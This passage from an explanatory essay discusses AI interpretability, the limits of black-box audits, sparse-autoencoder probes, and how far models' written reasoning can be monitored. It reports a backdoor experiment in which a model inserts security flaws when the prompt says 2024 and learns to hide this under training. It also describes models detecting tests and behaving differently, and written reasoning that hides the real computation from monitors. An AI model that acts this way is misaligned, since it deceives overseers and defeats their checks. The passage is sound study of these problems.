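But other studies cited by Hatherley and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made people defer to the machine more, and that in some cases teams of people and AI did worse with explanations than without them. Even empty explanations can raise people's trust in a system. Hatherley and colleagues suggest countermeasures, such as making doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the AI's answer.

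The best evidence for the pixel maps concerns how accurate doctors and AI are together, which is a matter of reliability. A hospital could justify the maps as it would any other aid, by testing whether doctors make fewer mistakes with them, but a good result wouldn't mean that the maps correctly describe how the model works.

### What testing from outside can miss

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs will overlook serious faults. Auditors can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words. They have to guess which inputs matter, and tests chosen this way don't reliably find failures that ordinary test sets don't provoke, such as a hidden response to a particular phrase.

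Outside tests also make it hard to trace a failure to its source. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give instructions for making a weapon. The refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. An auditor who cannot examine the two separately doesn't know what would happen if someone got around the filter. Developers who know the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

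Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have access to the model's weights and internal values, and to documents about its training data and development. Much of what they recommend requires this access but not an understanding of how the model works. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, make that change, and repeat. An auditor can also briefly retrain a model to see whether a dangerous ability returns. Either test may reveal a fault without revealing its mechanism. Casper and colleagues also list the study of internal mechanisms as a use of the same access.

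Barez and colleagues add reasons why good test results may not carry over to use. Language models learn from so much text that it may include the test questions, and even a single copy can inflate a score. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This is a problem for the reliability argument, which depends on tests and later use being samples from the same source. If a model can tell them apart, even a long record of good behaviour in tests may be little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

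In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested it only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on difficult examples often taught the model to hide it better. In later work, a simple probe could detect almost perfectly when the hidden behaviour was active.

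The probe detected behaviour that ordinary tests could miss, but it did not remove that behaviour or explain what inside the model led it to insert a flaw. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, which made it easy to check whether the probe was right.

### Whether understanding has made models safer

Barez and colleagues wrote their survey to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say many researchers in the field assume it does, but call this assumption "largely untested". To test it fairly, they argue, researchers must check whether people could have done the same job equally well without any knowledge of the model's internals. They also warn that this research risks creating false confidence when understanding is partial or mistaken.

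In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind compared two kinds of probe for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary probe, which uses all the internal values at one point in the model, was nearly perfect both on kinds of message in the training data and on kinds that were not. Probes built from about 20 sparse autoencoder features did well on the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

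If the features had captured the concept of harm and the ordinary probe had learned a shortcut, the result should have been the opposite. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders as a result.

The experiment tested one tool on one task. Sparse autoencoders lose some of the information in a model's internal values, and the task may have needed what was lost. Researchers still dispute whether a model's neurons are readable without them. In the experiment on comparing prices, the method based on the model's own intermediate variables held up much better than a probe. But that method required a known algorithm, and nobody has one for recognising harmful intent.

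At present, understanding a model seems to help most with narrow tasks that people can specify exactly. Companies use language models mainly for tasks that nobody can specify exactly, and for these a probe with a good track record may be the better monitor, even though it explains little.

### Written reasoning as a substitute

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which appears to offer an easier way to understand them. A user can find the wrong step in this reasoning, as a teacher can in a pupil's working. Companies also use the text to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

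But a model's written reasoning is part of its output, and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A model could get 158 for 226 − 68 by combining many partial rules, then write out the method taught in school. Each written line would be correct, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model could subtract numbers of any length.

The text is better evidence when the model can't solve a problem without it. The model then has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, so an error in the text is likely to affect the answer. How often this applies depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything.

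That amount has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives figures for mathematics. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models the institute had tested before. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the model took.

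A reader can therefore no longer assume that the model had to write out its reasoning to solve a 20-minute problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's warning, found that some of these properties were weakening faster than the institute had expected. A reader can still spot a mistake that the model writes down, but finding no mistake in the text is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model's computation contained none.
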